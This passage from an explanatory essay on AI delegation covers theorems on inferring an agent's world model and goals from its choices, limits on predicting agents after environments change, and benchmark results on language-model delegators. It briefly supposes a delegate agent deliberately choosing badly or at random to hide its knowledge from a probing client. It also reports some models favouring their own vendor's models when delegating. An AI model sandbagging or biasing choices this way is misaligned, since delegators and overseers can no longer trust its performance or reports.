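Richens and colleagues tried a simplified method, also based on runs, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors were:

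| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every training length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, apparently because the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate over the goals in the test. This version treats each either-or goal as a bet, and a low average failure rate limits how often the agent can choose the worse side when the odds are clearly uneven.

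Goals deeper than about 100 hardly reduced the error, probably because the agents themselves were slightly wrong. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a 20% chance from 100 tries is off by about 3 percentage points on average, close to the remaining error of 0.031. The method therefore seems to have recovered almost everything the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

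The agents were an easy case, though, because each had built an explicit world model from its random walk and used it to plan, even though the method had no access to that model. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a language-model agent, which may have no explicit model and may judge long sequences of events badly.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Choices reveal much less if an agent cares only about the result of its next action. Suppose North can also take a valley road, and the factory only ever asks it to reach the storage building that day. If North takes the mountain road, the factory learns that this road is at least as reliable as the valley road. But their success rates could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%.

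Richens and colleagues prove that, for any agent that is optimal at one-step goals, the agent's choices don't reveal P, the probability that an action leads to a given state. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same chance of leading to that state. Any choice is then optimal, whatever that chance is, so even a complete list of the agent's one-step choices can't rule out any value of P. Longer goals avoid this problem because the agent can repeat an action many times, and its options can depend on whether it reaches the state more or fewer times than a set number.

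The proof also assumes that the observer initially knows none of the probabilities. If the factory can offer a draw with known odds, one-step choices are enough. For example, North might prefer the mountain road to a draw with a 25% chance of winning, but prefer a draw with a 35% chance to the road. P must then be between 25% and 35%, provided North judges the odds correctly.

### Choices and success rates

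The theorem uses an agent's choices, while a capability model predicts its success. Both can reveal transition probabilities, but they are evidence of different things.

A success rate shows how the world works, even if the agent knows nothing about it. If an agent is told to "do a in s and arrive at s′" and does a, its success rate is the transition probability P. North succeeds at "take the mountain road and reach the storage building by evening" on 30% of trips, and so would a new driver who had never heard of the road. A delegator that knew the success rate for every task of this kind would have a complete model of the environment but might still know nothing about what the agent believed. These tasks also take only one step, so success rates can reveal P in exactly the case where choices can't.

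An agent's choices show what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose North wrongly believes that half of its trips on the mountain road arrive by evening. It will keep choosing "more than k" until k reaches 5, and the factory will conclude that P is about 50%. North's actual success rate will still be 30%, so a factory that has both figures can tell that something is wrong with North's judgement.

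The bound is of little use here because North now counts as a poor agent. At k = 4, it picks an option with a 15% chance of success over one with an 85% chance, a failure rate of 82%. For ten trips, that raises the bound to 0.34.

Richens and colleagues set out to recover the true environment and do not claim to show what an agent believes about it. But they point out that the same method recovers the agent's own world model if one instead assumes that the agent has such a model and chooses nearly optimally according to it. The factory needs this assumption to conclude that North believes the figure is 50%. Without it, North might know the true figure but be bad at working out the odds for ten trips.

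A complete capability model would contain both kinds of evidence, because it would cover either-or goals as well as each option separately. The mistaken North succeeds 85% of the time when the factory asks for "at most 4" and 15% of the time when it asks for "more than 4". If North succeeds only 15% of the time when it can choose between them, it must be choosing "more than 4". A delegator that could predict success on every goal could therefore also work out the agent's choices, except where both options are equally likely to succeed. It could then apply the method of Richens and colleagues without watching the agent choose, which extends the argument from the theorem to capability models.

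### An agent's estimates for several goals

An agent may also reveal its world model by sharing its own estimates of success. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, store Q-values. A Q-value estimates how well the agent will do at a goal if it takes a particular action now. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show how to recover transition probabilities from Q-values.

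The Bellman equation states that the value of an action is the average value of the situations it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Agents normally use it to learn values from experience of the environment, but someone who has the values can solve it for the probabilities instead. Suppose North shares these estimates for two goals:

| Situation | Chance of delivering this week | Chance of having the truck home tonight |
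|---|---|---|
| Truck reaches the storage building | 90% | 20% |
| Snow turns the truck back | 50% | 100% |
| Truck gets stuck | 10% | 0% |
| Truck is about to take the mountain road | 50% | 46% |

The delivery goal alone leaves many possibilities open. North's 50% would be correct if snow turned every truck back, or if half the trucks arrived and half got stuck. When the factory adds the second goal, only one solution remains, with 30% of trucks arriving, 40% turning back and 30% getting stuck.

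Letcher and colleagues prove that in environments with chance events and a finite number of states, it is enough to have as many goals as states, if the goals are sufficiently varied. The factory needs only two goals for three outcomes because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If every action's result is certain, a single goal is nearly always enough.

In tests, the method often needed few goals. Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model of a small four-room grid from one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when it could also be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. The model they recovered from its Q-values was good enough to plan movements at particular speeds, although the agent had trained only on positions. An agent that shared such detailed estimates for a few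 tasks could therefore give away knowledge useful for quite different ones.

The solution describes the world as the agent expects it to be if the numbers are the agent's own estimates, or the world itself if they are measured success rates. Either way, the delegator needs a figure for every action in every situation, which is far more than one success rate per skill. North would have no reason to publish a table like the one above to get work.

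### Random choices and hidden states

An agent's knowledge is harder to infer when the agent sometimes chooses at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents, but only for failure rates below 0.5, because an agent can reach 0.5 by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing about P. One of the two options always comes true, so a coin toss succeeds half the time, which is at least half as good as the best possible choice.

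Below that limit, the guarantee is weaker than for agents without randomness. With 25 trips and P = 0.5, the bound rises from the original 0.10 to 0.18 for an agent that always does as well as possible, and from 0.13 to 0.28 for one with a failure rate of 0.4. The factory would also have to offer each goal many times to find out which option North preferred.

A delegate could protect its knowledge by making some choices at random. If North tossed a coin at k = 3, its chance of success would drop from 65% to 50%. The loss is larger when the options differ more in their chances of success, and can reach half of the agent's chance of success on a goal. But those goals also reveal less, because a wide range of probabilities would lead to the same choice.

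Cifuentes also proves that the result for random agents still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even though a driver with no view of the road could hardly learn how often it was passable. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blindfolded driver who moves at random will eventually make all ten trips, and may achieve the goal without knowing it. The driver needs knowledge only for the first choice between the two options, and the theorem assumes that this choice is a good one.

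As Cifuentes acknowledges, the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, because an agent that sees nothing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion for agents with a limited view. Two environments can differ in their hidden workings and still look the same from outside, so good performance doesn't always show which one the agent is in.

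Nayebi instead describes a situation by a list of tests and the probability of passing each one. Each test is a series of actions and a set of observations that count as success. Such a list is a very detailed capability model for an agent that follows instructions. A complete list predicts everything anyone could observe next, even if the hidden causes remain unknown.

### What a delegator could extract in practice

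The number of questions grows quickly with the size of the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the delegator asks about goals that cover 25 attempts and halves the range with each question, it needs about five questions per probability, or 10,000 in total. Real tasks have far more states. A contract with 40 clauses, each either sound or faulty, has about a trillion.

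A delegator would therefore have to pick a few probabilities it cared about and be free to set its own tasks. Theorems of this kind treat the agent as a rule that turns a known task into a policy, and they recover the world model by giving that rule different tasks (*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, 2026). A record of ordinary work covers only the tasks that clients brought. A client that asked North to choose between "at most 3" and "more than 3" arrivals would also make its purpose obvious, and North could refuse or deliberately choose badly.

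The method recovers general facts about how the world behaves, but these are only part of an agent's private information. If B, the contract checker with a database of old disputes, had to choose between suitable tasks, its choices might reveal how often courts reject a certain type of clause, but they would not reveal the names in the database, B's instructions or which tools it used. Nayebi adds that even perfect transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. The factory could learn the success rates of both roads and still not know whether a truck that got stuck on the mountain road would have got through the valley that day.

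Agents are also much better at some goals than at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a suboptimal agent that bases its choices only on its goal and the current state will fall below any fixed standard on some goal, once goals can be long enough. They therefore drop the requirement that the agent be good at everything, and test each transition separately with goals that depend on that transition alone. If the agent does well on those goals, its choices accurately reveal that transition's probability, even if it does badly on other goals.

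They tried this on an agent that had explored only part of a 625-cell maze. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often went in circles.

But the test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so whoever runs it must already have that probability or a good estimate of it. An auditor with a simulator could use the test to find where an agent is reliable, but the factory could use it to check what it had inferred about the mountain road only if it already knew how often trucks got through. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour would count as competent under some false model of the world, and an observer who sees only the behaviour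 can't rule that model out.

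## The view that behaviour leaves an agent's beliefs undetermined

A false model of the world can explain an agent's behaviour as well as the true one. This may not matter while the agent keeps doing the same work, but the two models can predict different behaviour once its circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still predict after such a change.

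Proponents of this view mention a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. In cold winters, the bear would do the same if it believed that short days make food scarce. The two beliefs would lead to different behaviour only in a warm winter, so an observer who has seen only cold winters can't say what the bear will do in a warm one.

Bellot and colleagues use "belief" in an "as if" sense, to mean any probability implied by a model that reproduces the agent's choices. They make no claim about how the agent produces those choices.

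### Two models of the same patients

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease, say a tablet and an injection, to help as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe. These types stand for differences such as fitness and attitudes to health.

The observer has an unlimited record of each treatment, showing patients' blood pressure and whether they recovered. The AI has learned the same frequencies exactly, an assumption that Bellot and colleagues call grounding. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone normal blood pressure. The AI's beliefs about these patients could follow either of two models:

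| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | What works without it | What works with it, Model 1 | What works with it, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| 2 | Abnormal | Injection | Neither | Tablet |
| 3 | Abnormal | Tablet | Injection | Tablet |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Abnormal | Neither | Injection | Tablet |

Without the second drug, both models give a recovery rate of 60% for the injection and 40% for the tablet. With the second drug, Model 1 gives 80% for the injection and 20% for the tablet, while Model 2 gives 40% for the injection and 80% for the tablet. So once the second drug was introduced, an AI that had learned Model 1 would choose the injection and one that had learned Model 2 would choose the tablet, although their records before that would be identical.

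More patients of the same kind wouldn't help, because the models make the same predictions for all of them. Their predictions differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure has never been normal. Types 1 and 4 have normal blood pressure without help, but they differ from the other patients in hidden ways, so their results may not apply to the others.

### How far the record narrows the answer

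The record still limits what the AI can believe. On the injection, 40% of all patients had normal blood pressure and recovered, and the second drug changes nothing for them. The other 60% might all recover or all stay ill, so the AI could expect a recovery rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. On the tablet, 20% had normal blood pressure and recovered, and another 20% had normal blood pressure and stayed ill, which leaves a range from 20% to 80%.

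Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the result the AI expects from one decision minus the result it expects from another. The lowest possible gap pairs the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other:

- injection minus tablet: 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4;
- tablet minus injection: 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8.

In each sum, the first number is the share of patients who had normal blood pressure and recovered on the treatment named first. The next number is the share who had normal blood pressure and stayed ill on the other treatment. The ranges give the same results, as 0.4 − 0.8 and 0.2 − 1.

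The observer can rule out the tablet only if the injection's lowest gap is above zero, and can rule out the injection only if the tablet's lowest gap is above zero. Both lowest gaps are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. The injection's lowest gap can't be higher than −0.4, because Model 2 gives it exactly that gap. Without any record, both lowest gaps would be −1.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if only one decision remains. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. With five, an observer might be able to rule out a dangerous treatment without knowing which of the other four the AI would choose, and that may be enough for safety.

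The condition for weak predictability is simple when the change fixes one fact that the treatments themselves don't affect. Let p be the share of patients for whom the fact already held, and let g be one treatment's lead over another among those patients. The observer can rule out the weaker treatment exactly when

p × g > 1 − p.

The left side is the lead in the record, averaged over all patients, and the right side is the share of patients for whom the record contains nothing relevant. In the example, all patients with normal blood pressure recovered on the injection and half of them on the tablet, so g is 0.5. But p is only 0.4, so the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 on the right. For the left side to be larger with the same lead, more than two thirds of patients would need to have had normal blood pressure. If half or fewer did, no lead would be large enough.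 The general condition that Bellot and colleagues prove also covers cases where the AI knows other facts about the patient.

Records from several settings can narrow the range further. Suppose the change will give everyone normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol, and that 40% of patients already have normal blood pressure and 80% already have normal cholesterol. If the two are unrelated, only 32% of patients have both, which is too few to rule anything out. But if the observer has also watched the AI on a ward where everyone had normal blood pressure, 80% of those patients had both, and a lead of more than 25 points would settle the matter.

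Vague information about the change has the opposite effect. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no record can rule out any decision, because the AI might interpret the news in any way. If both sides also know that the share of patients with normal blood pressure will rise from 40% to 90%, the limits for those patients improve only to about −0.55 and −1.

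Assumptions about causes can narrow the range of possible answers more than data can. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients with naturally normal blood pressure would be a fair guide to how everyone on the second drug would do. The injection would then certainly be better, by 100% to 50%. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also narrows the range. But it is hard to know whether the assumption is true and whether the AI shares it.

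Their limits widen if the AI's beliefs only roughly match the record. They report limits of −0.55 and −0.88 when the probabilities can be off by up to 10 percentage points. They found these figures by trying random sets of probabilities, which tends to miss the extremes. The exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9.

### Fairness and harm

Some beliefs stay hidden even if the environment doesn't change. Suppose 70% of women recover on the injection, and an observer wants to know whether the AI regards its treatment of them as fair. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, the treatment is fair if the AI believes that the same women would have done equally well had they been men. The observer can't tell from the record whether the AI believes this, and results for actual men don't settle it, because the men may differ from the women in hidden ways.

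The AI could therefore believe that 0% of the women would have recovered had they been men, or 100%, or anything in between. The fairness gap is that rate minus the actual 70%, so it could be anywhere from −70 to +30 points. Zero is always in the range, so an observer can never prove that the AI considers its decisions unfair. The range is also always 100 points wide, so the observer can't show that the AI considers them nearly fair either. A delegator can check whether a delegate's results differ between groups, but not whether the delegate thinks group membership caused the difference.

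Bellot and colleagues say in their introduction that an observer can't infer an AI's view of harm from its behaviour either, but their theorem on harm shows something weaker. They count a decision as harmful to a patient who would have done better under the alternative. Under the theorem, an observer can't tell from the AI's behaviour exactly how much harm it thinks it causes, but can narrow the amount to a range.

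The printed formula for this range can't be right, because it makes harm certain when both treatments always work. The standard limits for overlapping events give a sensible answer. If 60% recover on the injection and 40% on the tablet, the injection could harm anywhere from nobody to all 40% who would have recovered on the tablet. Splitting the patients by blood pressure lowers the maximum to 20%, since everyone with normal blood pressure recovers on the injection. In both models, the injection harms the 20% of patients who are type 3.

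### Goals that fit the same behaviour

So far the observer has known what the AI is trying to achieve. But the AI might have learned to aim for something that usually accompanies recovery, such as a good blood test. If at least 90% of patients who recover also have a good test, the lowest preference gaps become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how recovery and the test result are related, both return to −1.

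Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour in an environment the observer already understands. It represents goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons behaviour never determines a single reward function.

Suppose North, the carrier that can use a mountain road or a valley road, always takes the valley road. It might be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case any behaviour is optimal. Multiplying all its rewards by ten would also leave its behaviour unchanged. These two ambiguities are fairly harmless, but we also can't tell whether North chooses the valley road because it is faster or because it has no toll, and that matters if the valley road later gets a toll. A carrier that cares about speed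 will stay on it, while one that cares about money may leave.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity. They show a way around it for agents that choose better options more often but not always. The odds that such an agent picks an option show how much better the agent considers it. In the simplest version, the difference in value is the natural logarithm of the odds. If North takes the valley road three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is about 1.1.

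That number still mixes immediate and later rewards. The valley road might be better today, or it might leave the truck in a better place for tomorrow. Suppose the job lasts two days and North gives tomorrow's rewards 90% of the weight of today's. If it chose the valley road only two times out of three when tomorrow's weight was 50%, the difference would be 0.69. The two equations are

today + 0.9 × tomorrow = 1.10 and today + 0.5 × tomorrow = 0.69,

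and they have one solution, with an advantage of about 0.2 today and 1.0 tomorrow. Cao and colleagues prove that two such weights, or two sufficiently different environments, can reveal the whole reward function up to a constant. A delegator could rarely change how much a delegate cares about tomorrow, but it might be able to watch the delegate in two environments.

One kind of evidence can also resolve ambiguity that another leaves, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The paper notes that researchers have often added assumptions until only one reward function fits the data. If those assumptions are wrong, that reward function may be wrong too.

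A delegator may not need a single explanation of an agent's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If the valley road has no toll and nobody plans one, the factory can rely on North to take it without knowing why.

The problem is worse when the observer knows neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs. North might avoid the mountain road because it thinks snow often blocks it, or because it thinks the road is usually clear but can't risk losing a truck. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign a world model and goals even to an agent that acts at random. Finding a model that fits an agent's choices is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything.

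### Why the two theorems don't conflict

Despite appearances, this is compatible with the theorem that an observer can extract a world model from a capable agent's choices, because the two theorems give the observer different powers and address different questions. Richens and Everitt worked on both papers, and the preprint of the extraction paper also lists Bellot.

In the extraction theorem, the observer can give a competent agent any number of goals, including long and artificial ones, and wants to know how the agent's present environment behaves. In the medical example, the AI has one goal, and the observer has to predict what the AI will do after the environment changes.

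Even a perfect extraction would not show what the AI in the medical example expects the second drug to do. The method recovers the probability of each result of each action, and Model 1 and Model 2 agree on these probabilities for both the injection and the tablet. For the injection, they are 40% for normal blood pressure and recovery, 20% for abnormal blood pressure and recovery, and 40% for abnormal blood pressure and continued illness.

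Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the agent's side, showing that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Probabilities alone often don't show which of two things that happen together causes the other. If blood pressure and recovery improve together, healthy blood pressure might help patients recover, or recovery might bring their blood pressure back to normal. An AI can plan equally well in either case until someone controls blood pressure directly.

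If giving the second drug were one of the AI's usual actions, the transition probabilities would include the drug's effects. The two models would differ on them, so the observer could set goals that revealed which model the AI had learned. The factory can test North's beliefs about both roads in this way, but not its beliefs about a tunnel that nobody has built.

Random choices also have opposite effects in the two settings. Cifuentes found that they make a world model harder to extract. In the medical example they help the observer, who learns from results and needs the AI to have tried both treatments on all kinds of patient. If the AI always gave the injection, the observer would have no results for the tablet.

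### What this means for routing

Bellot and colleagues don't discuss delegation, but a hospital that must decide whether to give the AI patients on the second drug is a delegator with an unfamiliar task. The AI has tried both treatments and prefers the injection, which works for 60% of its usual patients. The AI's success on the new patients depends on what it believes about the second drug and on whether the belief is true:

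| Model that is true | Model the AI has learned | Treatment it chooses | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Model 1 | Injection | 80% |
| Model 1 | Model 2 | Tablet | 20% |
| Model 2 | Model 1 | Injection | 40% |
| Model 2 | Model 2 | Tablet | 80% |

All four rows fit the same record. In the contract example, a recovery is worth 10, the AI costs 1 and the hospital can get 5 without it. With those values, hiring the AI is worthwhile only if its success rate is above 60%. Depending on which row is correct, the hospital could gain 2 per patient by hiring it or lose as much as 4.

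The same gap in the record keeps the AI's beliefs private. A competitor that studied every past case would not learn what the AI expects the second drug to do. Suppose B, the contract checker, always flags a certain clause that limits liability. It may know that courts reject the clause, or it may have noticed that contracts containing it tend to have other faults. A competitor can copy this habit without learning the reason for it. If a new law makes the clause valid, the competitor won't know whether to keep flagging it, and the delegator won't know whether B will.

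Testing an agent on the new task makes the capability model more reliable, but it also reveals the agent's beliefs, and may do so before it shows how well the agent performs. If the hospital knew that the AI had learned one of the two models, it could tell which one from the AI's choice for a single patient on the second drug. It would need perhaps ten patients to get a fair idea of whether the treatment worked.

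The hospital could also ask the AI which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis and warn that a system's answers may not match its behaviour.

Their limits also describe the worst case, since they cover every model that fits the record, however contrived, without identifying which are likely. They also assume unlimited data and an agent whose choices follow from a consistent world model, which may not hold for a language model.

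A delegator that has to decide anyway can assign its own probabilities. If the hospital considers all four rows equally likely, it expects a recovery rate of 55%, worth 4.5 after the fee, and doesn't use the AI. If it thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right about the second drug, whichever model is true, the expected rate rises to 70% and it sends the patients to the AI. But the AI's record is the same in all four rows, so the hospital would have to base that 80% on something other than the record.

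## How detailed a capability model has to be for routing

A delegator's capability model can start with one success rate per agent, then add separate rates for each skill, each kind of task within a skill, and so on. More detail requires many more trials, so it is worth adding only if it helps the delegator choose better agents. Tests of routers suggest that coarse models provide most of the achievable gain, since trained predictors did little better than simple lookups. But Qiao's tests on software problems suggest that some detail matters, because separate records for isolated and chained problems helped the delegator avoid giving the quick editor work it couldn't do.

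### An experiment with five conditions

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May, tested whether language models delegate better when they have information about one another. It used 11 models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model took a turn as delegator on 425 tasks under each of five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs. The tasks included 133 from GAIA, 132 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline and retail customers under a company's rules, and 160 from BFCL, which tests whether an agent calls the right software functions over several turns.

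The delegator could do all the work itself or send parts of it to any of the other ten models, up to ten times per task. Each delegate received only the text the delegator wrote for it, not the earlier steps.

To build the profiles, Gao and colleagues first ran every model on a separate fifth of the tasks. A simple program labelled each step with at most one of seven skills, such as numerical calculation or handling long inputs, and they computed each model's success rate for each skill. They then varied what the delegator received:

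| Information about the other models | Calls scored | Sent to the best-rated model | GAIA | τ-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Profile curated from vendors' claims and public rankings, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Two outside models' written assessments, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
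| Measured success rates, on request only | 122 | 29.5% | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

The last three columns give the average quality of the finished work, which hardly changed. Across all tasks, the largest difference from the names-only condition was a drop of one point, which could easily be chance. The choice of delegate changed much more. A delegator picking at random from the ten others would choose the best-rated one 10% of the time. Delegators that had only names did slightly better than that, and those with curated profiles did slightly worse.

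All the profiles covered the same seven skills, so the experiment compares sources of information and ways of delivering it but doesn't compare coarse profiles with detailed ones.

### Why better choices left quality unchanged

Delegation was too rare for the choice of delegate to matter much. Without profiles, delegators made an average of 0.41 calls per task on GAIA, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.02 on τ-bench, or about 0.2 overall. Suppose each call came from a different task, and choosing the best-rated model over another raised the chance of success by 20 points. Increasing the share of calls sent to the best-rated model from 14.2% to 29.5% would then raise average quality by 0.2 × 0.153 × 20 = 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues' estimate had a standard error of 0.8 points, so they would probably have missed this gain.

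The delegators that could request profiles also made fewer than half as many calls. Of their 122 scored calls, 36 went to the best-rated model, compared with 48 of 339 when delegators had only names. Calls to the best-rated model fell, but calls to lower-rated models fell much more, so the best-rated model's share rose. The drop in calls may partly explain why the average cost of a task fell by about 6% on GAIA and 8% on BFCL. But the prompt may have caused that drop. In all four conditions with profiles, it included an instruction not to delegate when the gain was worth less than the cost, which the names-only prompt lacked.

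In the names-only condition, only 339 of about 930 delegation calls (estimated from the call rates) have a score, probably because a call is scored only if an earlier step in the task has a skill label. In the four conditions with profiles, 688 of the 832 scored calls were labelled with the same skill, making correctly formed tool calls, which is also the default label for many steps. The percentages therefore mostly show how often delegators chose the model rated best at that skill.

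### How reliable the ratings were

The highest-rated model may not be the best one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41 of the 52 profiling tasks that involved tool calls (79%), ranking fifth of the 11 models. With only 52 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be between 66% and 88%. Its rating for following company policy was based on just 11 tasks, of which it passed nine.

Suppose the true success rates of 11 models run from 65% to 85% in steps of two points, and each model has 52 results. The model with the highest measured rate would be the true best only about 40% of the time. The mistake would usually be small, because the chosen model would be one of the next best few. But a delegator that ignored the ratings and chose a slightly different model might do just as well, yet its choice would be scored as wrong.

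The scoring also favours delegators that received the measured rates, because Gao and colleagues used those rates to decide which choice was right. A delegator with the curated profile had to guess which candidate had the highest rate without seeing the rates. Its result of 7.5% shows that vendors' claims and public rankings differed from the measured rates, but not which better predicted success on new tasks.

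The score also leaves out cost. Under the routing rule, a cheap delegate with a 75% success rate can be a better choice than an expensive one with 80%. The profiles listed costs, and delegators were told in the prompt that cost mattered, so some decisions not to use the best-rated model may have been sensible.

### Better profiles or better use of them

Delegators could request the measured rates, but they still sent about 70% of their scored calls to a model other than the best-rated one. A few lines of code could pick the best-rated model every time. If the ratings are good enough to follow, delegators' poor use of them is a bigger problem than a lack of detail.

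Gao and colleagues conclude that how a profile reaches the delegator matters more than what it contains. They suggest that models that request a profile read it more carefully, while a list in the prompt encourages them to pick a familiar name. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even if every call were independent, a gap as large as the one between 20.8% and 29.5% would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and many of the calls came from the same few models. The list in the prompt also gave only each model's three greatest strengths and two greatest weaknesses, so a delegator that needed some other skill still had to request the full profile.

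Some delegators may have used the profiles well. Gemini 3 Flash's GAIA score rose from 40.6% to 57.1% when it could request profiles, and its share of calls to the best-rated model rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA in all four conditions with profiles, by 4.5 to 6.8 points. Gao and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and condition only once, and a few large changes would appear by chance among so many comparisons.

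Choosing a good delegate helps only if the delegator uses the answer well. *SwarmBench* (2026) had a language model grade how other models managed teams of agents. The managing models scored higher on assigning subtasks than on combining the results into a final decision.

### Models that prefer their own vendor

Some delegators favoured models from the company that made them. OpenAI had two models in the pool, so GPT-5.5 would have picked the other one 10% of the time by chance. It did so in about 19 of 52 calls, 3.65 times as often as chance. The ratio was 1.85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.53 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1.48 for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models were close to chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other Gemini model less often than chance, with a ratio of 0.70.

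DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratio comes from only 27 calls. The model chose its sibling five times, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance, and chance would produce five or more about 13% of the time. GPT-5.5's result is much too large to be explained by chance if its calls were independent.

Random choice is a poor baseline for measuring bias. Gemini 3 Flash may have chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was strong, and Gao and colleagues found that models from other vendors also favoured Google's and Anthropic's models. A fairer test would hide the names, or compare how often a model is chosen for the same task by delegators from its own vendor and from other vendors. If the preference appeared only when delegators could see the names, a more detailed profile might not remove it.

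### How much there was to gain

To estimate what perfect delegation could achieve, Gao and colleagues assumed that each delegator handed the whole task to the model rated best at the task's main skill, and that this model succeeded as often as it had in the profiling runs. Average quality would then rise by 15 to 31 points, from 40.7% to 67.5% on GAIA, from 69.5% to 84.8% on τ-bench and from 53.6% to 84.9% on BFCL.

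This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nothing is lost when a task is handed over and that coordination adds no overhead. If delegates managed only 70% of their measured success rates, the gains would shrink to between 6 and 19 points. Choosing the model with the highest of several uncertain ratings also leads the delegator to overestimate that model's ability. In the example with 11 models and 52 results each, the highest measured rate would average about 88%, although no model's true rate is above 85%. However, a delegator that chose a different model for each step might do better than one that handed over the whole task.

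Most of the estimated gain would go to weak delegators. MiniMax M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and would score an estimated 80% with perfect delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% without profiles, so it had almost nothing to gain. It also cost about $0.06 per task, compared with an average of $0.21 across all models. A user who knew only that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model for GAIA could have given it every question and beaten the 67.5% estimate without any table of skills.

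This supports the view that coarse profiles are enough, at least when one model is both much better and cheaper than average. The headroom figures don't measure how much a detailed profile would add, because they compare perfect delegation with the average model rather than the best single model.

### When a second agent helps at all

A delegator has to decide whether to delegate before choosing a delegate. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Each configuration paired a model with one of five arrangements: a single agent, several agents working separately, several under a coordinator, several discussing the task as equals, or a mixture of the last two. The tools, instructions and computing budget stayed the same.

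A fuller preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives the results by benchmark. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%:

| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
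| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. A single agent's success rate best predicted whether a team would help. Once that rate passed about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to help. In the published study, this threshold correctly predicted a team's effect in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

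A rule like this needs only the delegator's own success rate on each kind of task. But it predicts when teams will fail better than when they will succeed. Results on the three benchmarks below the threshold range from large gains to large losses. The preprint attributes the gains in finance to tasks that split easily into independent parts, so that one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before.

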